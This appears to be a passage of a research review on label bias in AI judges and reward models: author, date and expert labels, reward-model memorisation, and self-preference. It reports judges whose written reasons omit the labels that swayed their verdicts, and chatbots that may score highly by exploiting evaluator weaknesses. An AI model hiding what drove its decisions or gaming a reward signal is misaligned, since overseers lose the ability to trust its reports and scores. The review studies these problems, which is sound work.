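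Human readers also change their ratings, and the evidence for this is much more extensive than Queneau's thirty styles. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans report sixteen preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. Participants rated a poem or a short piece of fiction after being told, at random, that a person or an AI had written it. According to the University of Michigan's Ross School of Business, naming an AI as the author lowered ratings by 6.2% on average. This figure measures a change in ratings, so it isn't comparable to the 13.7-point shift in people's choices in the Queneau experiment.

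Most of the texts came from ChatGPT, so readers might have objected to AI authorship only when the writing was mediocre. Raj and colleagues therefore used five prize-winning short stories by human writers in their last experiment. Readers who believed that an AI had written the story rated it 0.39 points less appealing, as did those who believed that a person had written it with an AI's help.

The penalty was also hard to remove. Asking readers to judge objective quality and coherence instead of artistry did not reduce it, and neither did giving them an article about the impressive abilities of AI. Giving the AI a name and a personality made the penalty worse in one experiment, but two repetitions did not confirm this. Authenticity was the best statistical explanation. Readers found text labelled as AI-written less authentic, and once the analysis took this into account, the remaining penalty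 was no longer significant. However, Raj and colleagues measured authenticity without varying it independently, so they can't rule out that readers who disliked a text for other reasons also called it inauthentic.

Rating a text lower because it is labelled as AI-written is not always a mistake. Someone who reads a poem about grief may reasonably care whether the poet has grieved, and can take that into account when asked how much they enjoyed it. Haverals and Martin asked narrower questions, such as whether a text avoids the letter "e" or sounds like Cockney. The answers depend on the text's words, so a judge whose verdict changes with the label is over-sensitive to it.

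### Author tags on code

Author labels also affect judges outside literature, though less uniformly. In a small code-review experiment from 2026, a researcher asked three open models to review Python functions, each tagged with the name of the AI model that had supposedly submitted it. The reviewers were Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each had to answer MERGE to accept the code or TEST to check it first. The analysis used 63 functions, each in a correct version and a version with one planted bug.

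In the main condition, testing cost three minutes and merging a bug cost two hours. If p is the probability of a bug, merging without a test costs 120p minutes on average, so it is the better choice only when

120p < 3, that is, p < 2.5%

A reviewer that cannot run the code may reasonably consider the author's record, because a good record can bring p below the threshold. Reacting to the tag is therefore not necessarily an error here, although it was with the lipogram.

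Invented model names are the necessary control because they have no track record. The table shows how tags changed Qwen's probability of answering MERGE, averaged over correct and faulty code, with instructions in English, Polish or Chinese.

| Change from no tag | English | Polish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | +0.077 | −0.021 | −0.031 |
| Other developers' models that Qwen recognised | +0.100 | −0.010 | +0.015 |
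| "Claude Opus 4.6" | +0.189 | +0.031 | +0.080 |

With English instructions, most of the apparent trust in well-known models was a reaction to the presence of any name. Subtracting the effect of an invented name leaves an effect of only 0.023 for recognised models, and 0.112 for Claude Opus 4.6. The effect of an invented name, which cannot reflect evidence about the author, also changed sign with the language of the instructions, although the code and the tag stayed the same.

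The other reviewers behaved differently. gpt-oss was less likely to merge when a tag named a model family, and least likely when the tag read "an external assistant", which lowered its probability of merging by 0.20. It was most lenient towards OpenAI's models, whereas Qwen was harsher on its own family than on other recognised models. The three reviewers ranked authors differently, and none consistently favoured models from its own country.

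The researcher also moved the tag to different positions and checked that the reviewers could report who had submitted the code, which they did correctly 99.8% of the time. But there were few functions, one model generated them all, and the researcher personally checked only ten. The reviewers also answered without step-by-step reasoning. Such reasoning might have led them to find the bugs and rely less on the tag.

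### Did preference training cause the bias?

Haverals and Martin suggest that language models absorbed the bias against AI writing in training, "including through the preference signals on which they are aligned". They argue that RLHF teaches a model to treat human judgement as the standard, and that the model then defers to text labelled as human-written. They also suggest that the word "AI" often appears near criticism and correction in training texts.

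Both studies measured how finished models choose under different labels. Neither included a version of any judge from before preference training, and neither examined preference data. The agreement among fourteen judges from eight companies shows that the bias is widespread, but it doesn't show which stage of training causes it, because the companies all pretrain on large amounts of human text and then train further.

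The argument about deference is also missing a step, because RLHF rewards answers that people prefer, not the belief that people write better. Annotators for the open datasets described earlier apparently saw no author labels, so a reward model could not have learned a reaction to labels directly from their choices. The findings of Raj and colleagues suggest that if the annotators had seen labels, their choices would have contained the bias, and a reward model could have learned it.

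Annotators' preferences could still teach a model to disparage AI writing, even if the data has no author labels. When a user complains in the prompt that a draft sounds like a machine, annotators may prefer the answer that agrees. They may also prefer chatbots that speak modestly about their own creativity. Pretraining is a simpler explanation, but these experiments do not establish which explanation is correct.

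To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would test the same model at three points: after pretraining, after fine-tuning on example answers, and after preference training. At each point, they would present the same pairs of texts with true and reversed labels, in both orders. The pretrained model may not follow instructions reliably, so they would compare the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as the next word instead of relying on it to state a verdict. They need the middle version to separate the effect of the example answers from that of preference training.

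A larger label effect after preference training would still not show that training had made the model more sensitive to labels in particular, because training can make a model more decisive about everything. The researchers would also need to measure a preference unrelated to labels for comparison, such as how strongly the model prefers a lipogram that follows its rule to one that breaks it. These invented numbers, in log odds, illustrate the difference.

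| Version of the model | Effect of swapping labels | Effect of keeping the rule | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| After, more decisive | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| After, more biased | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the last row would support the suggestion that preference training increased the bias. To find out which preferences were responsible, the researchers could repeat the training without the comparisons that mention AI writing. The before-and-after comparison by Kumar and colleagues suggests that preference data has an influence, but only for identities stated inside answers, where the Reddit voters could see them.

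The label experiments test LLM judges and people, not scalar reward models. The equivalent test for a reward model would be to score one answer twice under the same prompt, once with the line "Human-authored" and once with "AI-authored". A meaningless line of similar length should serve as a control, since Qwen's response to invented names shows how much an added tag alone can affect the result.

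Even if reward models share the bias, it need not affect policy training. All the answers in a GRPO group come from the same policy, so they would all carry the same author label if it were true. The label would affect what the policy learns only if it changed the gaps between the answers' scores, for example by lowering the scores of inventive writing more than those of plain writing.

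## Labelling answers with a date or an expert source

Unlike a label on a lipogram, a label on a factual answer can be evidence of whether the answer is correct. Advice on tax thresholds from 1950 is almost certainly out of date, and an engineer's explanation of why bridges sway is more likely to be right than a stranger's guess.

Two related papers measure how strongly LLM judges react to such labels. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with labels for an answer's date and source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to six judges and added labels for the age, gender, ethnicity and education of the answer's author.

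### 1950 against 2025

Both papers use 100 pairs of texts from each of two datasets. ELI5 contains explanations that Reddit users wrote for a forum called "Explain Like I'm Five", and LitBench contains short stories written in response to a prompt. The judge reads the question or story prompt and both texts, followed by an invented label for each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)." In this example, the other label gives the year 1950. The judge chooses the better text and gives a brief reason, then judges the same pair with the labels swapped.

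The table gives the 2026 results. The shift is how many percentage points a story gained when its label changed from 1950 to 2025.

| Judge | Shift towards 2025, stories | Reasons mentioning the date, stories (%) | Reasons mentioning the date, explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0 | 46 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5 | 57 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0 | 0 |
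| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0 | 0 |

On explanations, the shift was 13 points for Gemini, 30 for GPT-4o, 32 for Qwen, and 37 for both Gemma and Llama, in each case larger than the same judge's shift on stories. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that labels, including dates, generally matter more for stories, but these five judges show the opposite. The date also mattered more for explanations in the 2025 experiment.

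Both texts always had a date, so the experiment cannot show whether "2025" helped or "1950" hurt. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each labelled score with the same judge's score without labels, though its labels concern whether the judge wrote the text. The year 1950 is also an extreme choice. Some judges may have reacted to an obvious contradiction, since a Reddit answer that mentions smartphones cannot date from 1950.

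A preference for recent dates also appears in search. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked four open models which of two passages was more relevant to a query, using passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant. They then dated the model's choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. The models reversed their choice in 8.9% to 25.2% of cases on average. The later date always went to the passage the model had rejected, so every reversal counts as a preference for recency, including any that happened only because added text changed a close decision.

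The effect was smaller when seven models ranked 100 passages with dates spread over a century. Fang and colleagues gave the newest dates to the lowest-ranked passages. The average passage moved by 2 to 5 places, and the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer.

### Expert, human, language model, unknown

In both papers, Marioriyad and colleagues derive an order of preference from their source labels: expert, human, language model, unknown. *The Silent Judge* gives the underlying percentages for GPT-4o on explanations, which are how often it chose the first explanation in the pair.

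| Labels | First explanation has the first label | Labels swapped | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert / unknown | 62 | 44 | 18 |
| Human / unknown | 54 | 47 | 7 |
| Human / language model | 45 | 41 | 4 |
| Language model / unknown | 43 | 39 | 4 |
| 2025 / 1950 | 72 | 42 | 30 |

The evidence for ranking "expert" highest comes from one judge and one dataset. It is also indirect, because no pair compared an expert with an ordinary human. When each label competed with "unknown", the expert label gained 11 points more than the human label, but with 100 pairs this difference is suggestive, not conclusive.

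The evidence that judges prefer the label "human" to "language model" is stronger, at least for stories. The shift towards the human label ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 for Gemma, consistent with the preference Haverals and Martin found in literary style. On explanations, the shift was only 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. For the same GPT-4o comparison, the 2026 paper reports 6 points and the 2025 paper reports 4.

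Labels describing the author as educated or uneducated had some of the largest effects. On stories, the shift towards the educated author was 8 points for GPT-4o, 46 for Llama, 65 for Claude and 74 for Qwen. However, "uneducated" is close to an insult, and few real evaluation prompts would contain it. These figures show how far a label can shift a judge's preference, but they are weak evidence of the effect of an ordinary job title.

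### How large an effect has to be

Both papers define their measure, the verdict shift rate, as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap. The tables report something else. Let a be the share of pairs in which the judge chooses whichever text has the label "2025" both times, and b the share in which it chooses whichever has "1950" both times. Then

flipped verdicts = a + b

net shift = a − b

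The table captions describe the net shift, and some of the values for gender are negative, which a share of flipped verdicts cannot be. The net shift gives only the minimum number of flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o's net shift of 30 points on explanations means that at least 30 of its 100 verdicts flipped, and perhaps many more.

The distinction matters most for small effects. A net shift of 6 points could come from six flips that all favour the human label. If flips were equally likely in either direction, a split that lopsided would occur about 3% of the time. The same 6 points could also come from 26 flips, 16 favouring the human label and 10 against it, and a split at least that uneven would occur about a third of the time. The papers do not report how many flips went in each direction.

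The other labels give a rough check on whether the date and expert effects could be due to chance. Swapping "male" and "female" produced shifts from −6 to +4 points with no consistent direction, and swapping "black" and "white" produced a shift of 8 points in one case. Effects of 6 or 7 points for a single judge are therefore no larger than shifts from labels that had no clear effect. The larger date effects are unlikely to be due to chance. Even if all 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts had flipped, chance would produce a net shift of 30 points less than 1% of the time.

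The wording of the labels evidently also affected how much the judges favoured the first text, so a single ranking of labels does not fully describe their behaviour. If a label affected only how the judges viewed the text it described, averaging the two label orders would cancel most of that effect, and the average rate of choosing the first text would be nearly the same for every pair of labels. Instead, for GPT-4o on explanations, that average varied from 41% with "language model" and "unknown" to 57% with the dates. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on stories, it varied from 56% to 82%.

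Repeating the prompts unchanged would have shown how many verdicts flip without a change of label. The judges ran at temperature zero, where a model always picks its most probable next word, but models accessed through an online service can still vary between runs. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) sent every original prompt twice to seven LLM judges. On varied user questions, GPT-4o changed about 5% of its verdicts between the two runs, and the newer Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9%. They subtracted this rate from the share of verdicts that changed when they altered the prompt, and called the remainder the excess. Random flips partly cancel out in a net shift, so they would not create a 30-point effect, but they make small effects less certain.

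### Reasons that leave out the label

In the 2025 experiment, neither judge ever mentioned a label in its reasons. In the 2026 experiment, mentions of the source stayed between 0% and 2%, even where the human label gained 45 points.

Many verdicts would have been the same without the label, so the reasons given for them need not mention it. The net shift gives a minimum for how many reasons should. When a judge changes its verdict after the labels are swapped, at least one of the two verdicts must differ from the one it would have given without labels. Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on at least 71 of 100 pairs of stories, so if random variation was small, at least 71 of its 200 verdicts (about 36%) depended on the dates. None of its reasons mentioned a date. For GPT-4o judging explanations, the minimum is 15%, and none of its reasons mentioned the label.

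Judges can also mention a label often without their verdicts shifting much. When judging explanations, Gemma mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons and Qwen did so in 46%, but their net shifts were 0 and −3 points. In some of these reasons, the judges may have dismissed the label as irrelevant. Searching the reasons for signs of bias would therefore suggest an ethnic preference that these two judges' verdicts do not show, and would miss Claude's preference for recent stories.

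Marioriyad and colleagues treat the reasons as a test of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering. But their output format, like the one in Haverals and Martin's experiment, puts the choice before the reason, so the judges only justify choices they have already made.

Putting the reasoning first might help, but it would not guarantee an accurate account. *The Silent Judge* cites an earlier experiment in which researchers placed the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. Models that reasoned before answering often followed the hint and rarely mentioned it.

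### When a date is evidence

Suppose that, before reading anything, a judge gives an answer from 1950 a 0.6 chance of being correct and an answer from 2025 a 0.9 chance. These numbers are invented. The judge then reads both texts, which are equally convincing. Bayes' rule says how to combine the date with the text:

odds after reading = odds before reading × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable such a text would be if the answer were correct than if it were wrong. The old answer's initial odds are 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises them to 6, a probability of 6/7, or about 0.86.

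| Evidence from the text | Old answer correct | New answer correct | Difference | Matching score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Likelihood ratio 4 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Likelihood ratio 100 | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

A quick reading by someone who knows little about the subject might give a likelihood ratio of 4, while checking each step might give a ratio of 100. The stronger the evidence from the text itself, the less the date should matter.

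The last column translates the difference into the scale of a reward model. Assume that people prefer a correct answer to a wrong one and choose at random if both are correct or both are wrong. If the two answers' chances of being correct are independent, the probability that someone prefers the new answer is

½ + ½ × (chance that the new answer is correct − chance that the old one is)

The corresponding score gap is the log-odds of that probability. An ideal reward model would therefore give the new answer a noticeable bonus when the text reveals little, and almost none when the text settles the matter.

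A judge that must pick a winner cannot indicate how far apart the two chances are. It should choose the new answer in every row, even when the chances are 0.999 and 0.993. A flipped verdict therefore does not show whether the judge gave the date a lot of weight or used it only to break a tie.

The date changes an answer's initial odds from 1.5 to 9, a factor of 6. Under the rule, when one text is more convincing than the other, the verdict should flip with the labels only if the more convincing text's likelihood ratio is at most 6 times the other's. If one explanation contains a mistake that the judge can recognise, the correct explanation should win under either date. Neither paper by Marioriyad and colleagues separates close pairs from clear ones, so their results do not show how many of the flips on explanations were errors.

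The right initial odds also depend on the question. A 1950 explanation of why the sky is blue may be as good as a new one, but a 1950 explanation of how phones find their location would be useless. A judge that penalises both equally is too sensitive to the date on the sky question, even if its penalty is right on the phone question.

This defence of using the date mostly fails for stories. A story is not correct or incorrect, and the judge can read the whole text, so the year does not help it assess whether the plot holds together. Claude 3 Haiku's 71 points on stories are therefore much harder to justify than GPT-4o's 30 points on explanations.

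Likewise, an experiment has to measure accuracy as well as changes of mind to find out whether a model gives an expert's credentials the right weight. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) varies the expertise of an endorser over four levels in scientific, legal and medical tasks, and reports that models give more weight to higher levels even when the task stays the same. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) compares an objection from a labelled expert with one from an anonymous source, keeping the initial answer and the evidence fixed, and tests whether the additional revisions correct errors or create them. Both papers study models that answer questions, but the comparison would suit judges too. If the label "expert" made a judge choose the correct answer more often, the reaction would be useful, however many verdicts it changed.

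### Dated documents

Two studies of how models use dates when answering questions from documents got different results. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) found that dates alone changed little, while *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) found that dates redirected about half of some models' answers. Both studies tested Qwen2.5 72B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference.

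Ahmed and colleagues collected cases in which official guidance had changed. One example is *Chevron*, a doctrine under which American courts deferred to government agencies until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024. For 50 cases with a clear end date, they gave each model one historical document and two possible answers, and changed only the date of the question. The old answer was correct on the earlier date and wrong on the later one. A model that used the date perfectly would switch answers in all 50 cases.

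The table shows the share of cases in which each model gave the old answer while it was still valid, minus the share in which it gave that answer after it had expired.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

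The large models could compare dates almost perfectly once they had the guidance's expiry date. Without it, the date of the question was not enough to work out the answer, because a document from 2015 does not show whether the rule changed in 2018, in 2024 or never. The low figures in the first column therefore partly reflect missing information, not only a failure to use the date.

Oh and colleagues gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page. In one example, the older version had an ice hockey player at the Columbus Blue Jackets and the newer one had him at the Boston Bruins. Each version came with the time of its last edit and the date on which someone had supposedly downloaded it. The question asked about a day when the newer version was already available. At first, the newer version had that day as its download date and the older version had the following day. The researchers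 then swapped the download dates and left the edit times unchanged.

Downloading an old page doesn't update its contents, so the download date should not have changed the answer. But the share of answers that matched the newer version fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open models. For Qwen2.5 72B, it fell from 77.1% to 28.3%, and most of the answers that changed matched the older version instead. In a smaller test, the share still fell by 37.9 to 50.8 points when the models were told not to choose by download date. The effect was even larger with invented companies and people, so it does not depend on facts the models learned in training.

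The two studies used dates differently. Ahmed and colleagues provided one document, and the model had to infer from a date that the document no longer applied. Oh and colleagues provided two conflicting documents, and a date that matched the question made one of them look like the right choice. The models were under-sensitive to the date in the first study, where they should have changed their answer, and over-sensitive in the second, where they should have kept it.

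In the judge experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, as in the design with two documents, the model has to choose between two texts, each labelled with a date. It can choose based on the labels alone, without working out whether either text is out of date.

A preference for recent dates can nevertheless improve a system. When Ahmed and colleagues added a step that ranked retrieved documents partly by recency, errors caused by outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10.0 points, provided the dates were accurate. Incorrect dates could make the ranking favour outdated documents.

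### Newer judges and scalar scores

The judges that Marioriyad and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. When Oh and colleagues swapped the download dates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on 128 Wikipedia pages, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points, within the margin of error. Reasoning may partly explain this. Letting Qwen3.5 35B reason before answering reduced the loss in accuracy from 30.1 points to 11.1. But Nemotron 3 Nano, another reasoning model, lost 51.8 points.

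Lukassen and colleagues ran the closest test of newer judges, but without dates or expert authors. They credited the worse of two answers to a famous recent model and the better one to an old, weak model. None of the five 2026 judges reacted enough to count as biased, which required an excess reliably above 5 points. The same was true when the prompt included a claim that up to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. However, the researchers instructed the judges to ignore the assistants' names, and the prompt in the date experiments had no such instruction. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone also still changed many of the newer judges' verdicts, so they are not robust in general.

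A date can also affect an evaluation without reaching the judge. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the researchers changed only the date in the answering model's instructions, and a GPT-5.4 judge compared the answers without seeing the dates. In 83% and 85% of its decisive verdicts on two Llama models, the judge preferred the answer written under the usual date to the one written under a date the researchers had chosen by optimisation. For the other four models, it showed no significant preference. The judge was responding to differences between the texts themselves, so removing date labels from its input would not have helped.

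None of these experiments measured how a scalar reward model responds to a date attached to an answer. Lukassen and colleagues left reward models out because five of their nine kinds of test change the order of the answers or refer to them by name, which makes no sense for a model that scores each answer alone. They tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Under four of the tests, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without reversing the verdict, and the verdict flipped about as often. If reward models behave similarly, counting only reversed rankings would miss about half of the affected cases, and even a small change in score can alter training.

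The test suggested earlier for author labels would also work for dates, using "Written in 1950" and "Written in 2025" as the added lines. Researchers would also need some questions whose answers have changed since 1950 and some whose answers have not, with correct and faulty answers to each. A good reward model would give the recent date a bonus only on questions whose answers have changed, and that bonus would shrink as the text showed more clearly whether the answer was right.

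## Origins the reward model is never told

Annotators apparently saw no author labels, so a reward model trained on their choices can connect an answer with its author only through style. A few habits may be enough to identify the likely author. Suppose one of 21 chatbots opens 30% of its answers by mentioning that it is an AI, while the others do so 5% of the time, and it also ends with a question six times as often as they do. If the two habits are independent, an answer with both is 36 times as likely to come from this chatbot as from any one of the others. The odds that this chatbot wrote the answer rise from 1:20 to 36:20, a probability of about 64%.

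Those numbers are invented, but the answers in PRISM do differ in ways like these. Verhoeven and colleagues' automated search for the main differences between paired answers found one-word replies, blank replies and disclaimers about being an AI.

If answers with a chatbot's habits usually lose comparisons, training lowers the reward model's score for any answer with those habits, whether or not the model can identify the chatbot.

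### Comparisons in and out of the training data

Verhoeven and colleagues wanted to know what a reward model learns from a particular comparison and what it could have worked out from the others. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset. Each comparison was in 20 subsets and missing from five. For every comparison they calculated

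counterfactual memorisation = average p when trained on it − average p when it was held out

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the person preferred. If p averages 0.95 in training and 0.90 when held out, memorisation is only 0.05, because other comparisons had already taught the model what it needed. If the averages are 0.95 and 0.30, memorisation is 0.65.

They did this with two datasets, using 57,900 comparisons from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment. Only the first turn of a PRISM conversation compared different models, and later turns compared two answers by the model that had won the first. The Community Alignment answers all came from Llama 3.3 70B, so recognising the answering model could not help.

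Verhoeven and colleagues held out whole users, so no one person's tastes appeared in both training and test data, but they did not hold out whole answering models. When a comparison is withheld, a reward model can therefore still learn a general rule such as "this chatbot's answers usually win". That rule raises or lowers both averages, so their measure detects exceptions to the rule better than the rule itself.

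They also trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out comparisons was best after one. It fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. The extra passes probably increased memorisation, but training for several passes is not unusual. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models for their benchmark paper, *RewardBench 2*, and found that a second pass sometimes improved accuracy.

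### How much model identity explains

To find out which comparisons the reward models memorised, Verhoeven and colleagues described each answer with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' own records of users and answering models. They trained a small neural network to predict the two averages and the memorisation score from the differences between the paired answers. They then used a method called SHAP to divide each prediction into parts:

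prediction = average prediction + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

A feature's contribution is the change in the prediction when the feature is revealed, averaged over the possible orders of revealing the features. The table shows the average size of these contributions for three groups of features in PRISM. The last column shows how much of the variation in memorisation each group explains by itself.

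| Group of features | In training | Held out | Memorisation | Variation in memorisation explained alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which models wrote the answers | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 2% |
| Difference between the user's two ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 21% |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 1% |

Model identity made the largest contribution to all three predictions, and Verhoeven and colleagues call it the strongest determinant in PRISM. But by the measure in the last column, it explains almost nothing, and the user's rating difference explains far more. Both results can hold if identity matters mainly in combination with other features. The rating difference also has an advantage because the loss used to train the PRISM reward models included it.

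The reward models clearly favoured some answering models. When a person rejected a favoured model's answer, the reward model gave that person's choice a somewhat lower probability if it had trained on the comparison, and a much lower one if it had not. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models associate each model's style with users' preferences and memorise the exceptions.

Even a perfect predictor would show higher memorisation of upsets. If chatbot A beats chatbot B 70% of the time, for reasons not visible in the two texts, the best prediction is always 0.7 for A. The person's choice then starts with a probability of 0.7 when A wins and 0.3 when B wins. Training on the comparison until that probability is close to 1 adds about 0.3 when A wins and 0.7 when B wins. High memorisation of upsets therefore does not prove that the reward model relied too much on style.

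SHAP also explains the small prediction network, not the reward model's own computation. The network accounts for 56% of the variation in the training average, 52% in the held-out average and 39% in memorisation. If a favoured chatbot also writes longer answers, the method has to divide the credit between identity and length, and the data do not determine the right division. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations and say that a causal claim would require changing the reward model's internal representations. A simpler experiment would be to rewrite one chatbot's answers in another's style, have people check that the content is the same, and score both versions under the same prompt.

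A smaller version of the experiment with Llama 3.2 3B gave similar results. Memorisation was slightly higher, and the same groups of features predicted it best in PRISM. The finding is therefore unlikely to be specific to one very small model. But both models belong to the same family, and Verhoeven and colleagues draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

### Where the person asking came from

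In Community Alignment, where one model wrote all the answers, a different unstated origin stood out: the user's education level. The reward models predicted the choices of users with at most a secondary education poorly when those choices were held out, but fitted them well after training on them. The researchers who built the dataset had recruited nearly all of these users in a second wave, to make the sample less educated. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in their English or the topics they discussed, and conclude that the reward models memorise this user trait through the prompts and preferences.

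That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A group whose choices are harder to predict would produce the same numbers, because the reward model would have to learn each choice separately. It would not need to detect who belonged to the group. Detecting the group could help only if it changed which answer the reward model scored higher.

### Popular models and overrated models

A reward model can reasonably prefer certain chatbots if their answers are better. In PRISM, the reward models and the users ranked the 21 answering models in much the same order, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) of 0.81 to 0.85. Ties aside, this means they agreed on which model was better in about 91% to 93% of pairs. Much of what looks like favouritism may therefore be an accurate estimate of what these users liked. But a reward model can get the order right and still give a popular chatbot too large a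 lead, in which case it will favour that chatbot's answer on occasions when it is worse.

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, looked at the size of the lead. They took human preferences from Chatbot Arena, which turns its users' votes into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. The ratings imply a win rate for any two models:

expected win rate of model O = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo of R − Elo of O) / 400))

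A model rated 100 Elo points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. Zhu and colleagues had five reward models score many chatbots' answers to the 805 AlpacaEval questions. They converted the score gaps into predicted win rates with the Bradley-Terry formula and compared these with the win rates implied by the chatbots' Elo ratings.

Chatbots with higher Elo ratings generally scored higher, but some scored much higher than their ratings justified. The worst case was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a 9-billion-parameter model further trained on preferences. Zhu and colleagues compared it with GPT-4o-mini and calculated

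mismatch = |predicted win rate − expected win rate| / max(expected win rate, 1 − expected win rate)

which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for the largest possible error. The five reward models ranged from 0.16 to 0.64, with one of Skywork's the highest. If the expected win rate were 40%, an overestimate of 0.64 would put the predicted rate at about 78%.

A reward model may be more consistent than individual voters, which would exaggerate a real lead. That cannot explain why the SimPO model sometimes scored above chatbots that people clearly preferred to it. But the comparison assumes that the Arena's mix of questions resembles AlpacaEval's, and a chatbot may do better on one set of questions than the other.

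When Zhu and colleagues scored all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection, many of the overrated chatbots with the highest scores were small models that had gone through preference optimisation, which trains a model to produce more of what a preference signal rewards. If that signal came from data or a reward model similar to the evaluator's, the chatbot may have learned the evaluator's weaknesses. The high scores would then come from the chatbot adapting to reward models, without any reward model having learned to recognise it.

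### Correcting scores by author

Zhu and colleagues' correction uses information about which model wrote each answer to change the training labels. They generated answers to 20,000 prompts with the SimPO model and GPT-4o-mini, and scored them with the reward model. They then added a constant to all the SimPO model's scores, chosen so that the model's average win rate matched the Elo prediction. They used the adjusted scores to decide which answer in each pair counted as preferred, and trained the reward model on these labels.

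The Skywork model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test built around subtle errors and differences in style, rose from 69.9% to 71.5%. On the test's chat questions, it rose from 68.7% to 73.9%. Training on the same answers with unadjusted labels had almost no effect, so the improvement came from the adjustment. None of the other four reward models gained as much, and the one with the smallest mismatch lost 0.3 points.

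The reward model can fit the new labels only through the answers' content and style. Answers with emojis won 357 times and lost 150 times under the old labels, but won 193 times and lost 313 times under the new ones. Bold text also went from an advantage to a disadvantage. The correction therefore trains the reward model to mark down features typical of the SimPO model's answers, whichever chatbot produced them. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether people dislike those features in other chatbots' answers. However, the corrected scores also agreed better with Elo for two chatbots that had not been used in the correction, which suggests that the original bias concerned a style shared by many models.

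In policy training with GRPO, an equal bonus for everything the policy writes would cancel out. A preference for emojis and bold text still affects training if some answers have more of them than others, and it moves the policy towards the style of the overrated chatbots.

### Answers from the reward model's own family

Reward models start as language models, so some of the answers they score come from related models. Malik and colleagues examined this in an appendix, using answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They found a slight but statistically significant tendency for reward models to favour answers from the model they were built on. The preference data used in training also made a difference.

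The analysis did not control for the quality of the answers. A reward model built on Llama might score Llama's answers highly because they are good. Comparing reward models from two families can remove much of this problem:

lean = (Llama-based model's gap, Llama answers minus Qwen answers) − (Qwen-based model's gap for the same answers)

If Llama's answers are better, both gaps increase and the difference between them stays the same. The scores would first need a common scale, and the gaps could still differ if one reward model were more sensitive to quality. Preference data is another possible confounder, so both reward models should train on the same comparisons.

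LLM judges have a related bias. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found judges favoured their own answers and those of closely related models, and attributed this to training on synthetic data. The judge sees no label showing which model wrote an answer. It may recognise its own style or simply prefer the sort of answer it would have written.

Policy training also tended to work better when the reward model came from the policy's own lineage, which self-preference does not readily explain. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimisation. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reasonably good reward models from its own lineage, trained on matching prompts, raised it to about the 60.3 scored by Tulu 3 8B DPO. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct often failed to improve it at all, even when they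 had the highest benchmark scores. Yet Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training.

The problem seems to start when the policy changes in response to the scores and begins to write answers that the reward model judges less reliably, though Malik and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. A general bias against Tulu's answers is a poor explanation, since it would lower all of the policy's scores together. Benchmark scores also remained a good guide when reward models only picked the best of 16 answers by Tulu.

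### Values inherited from the base model

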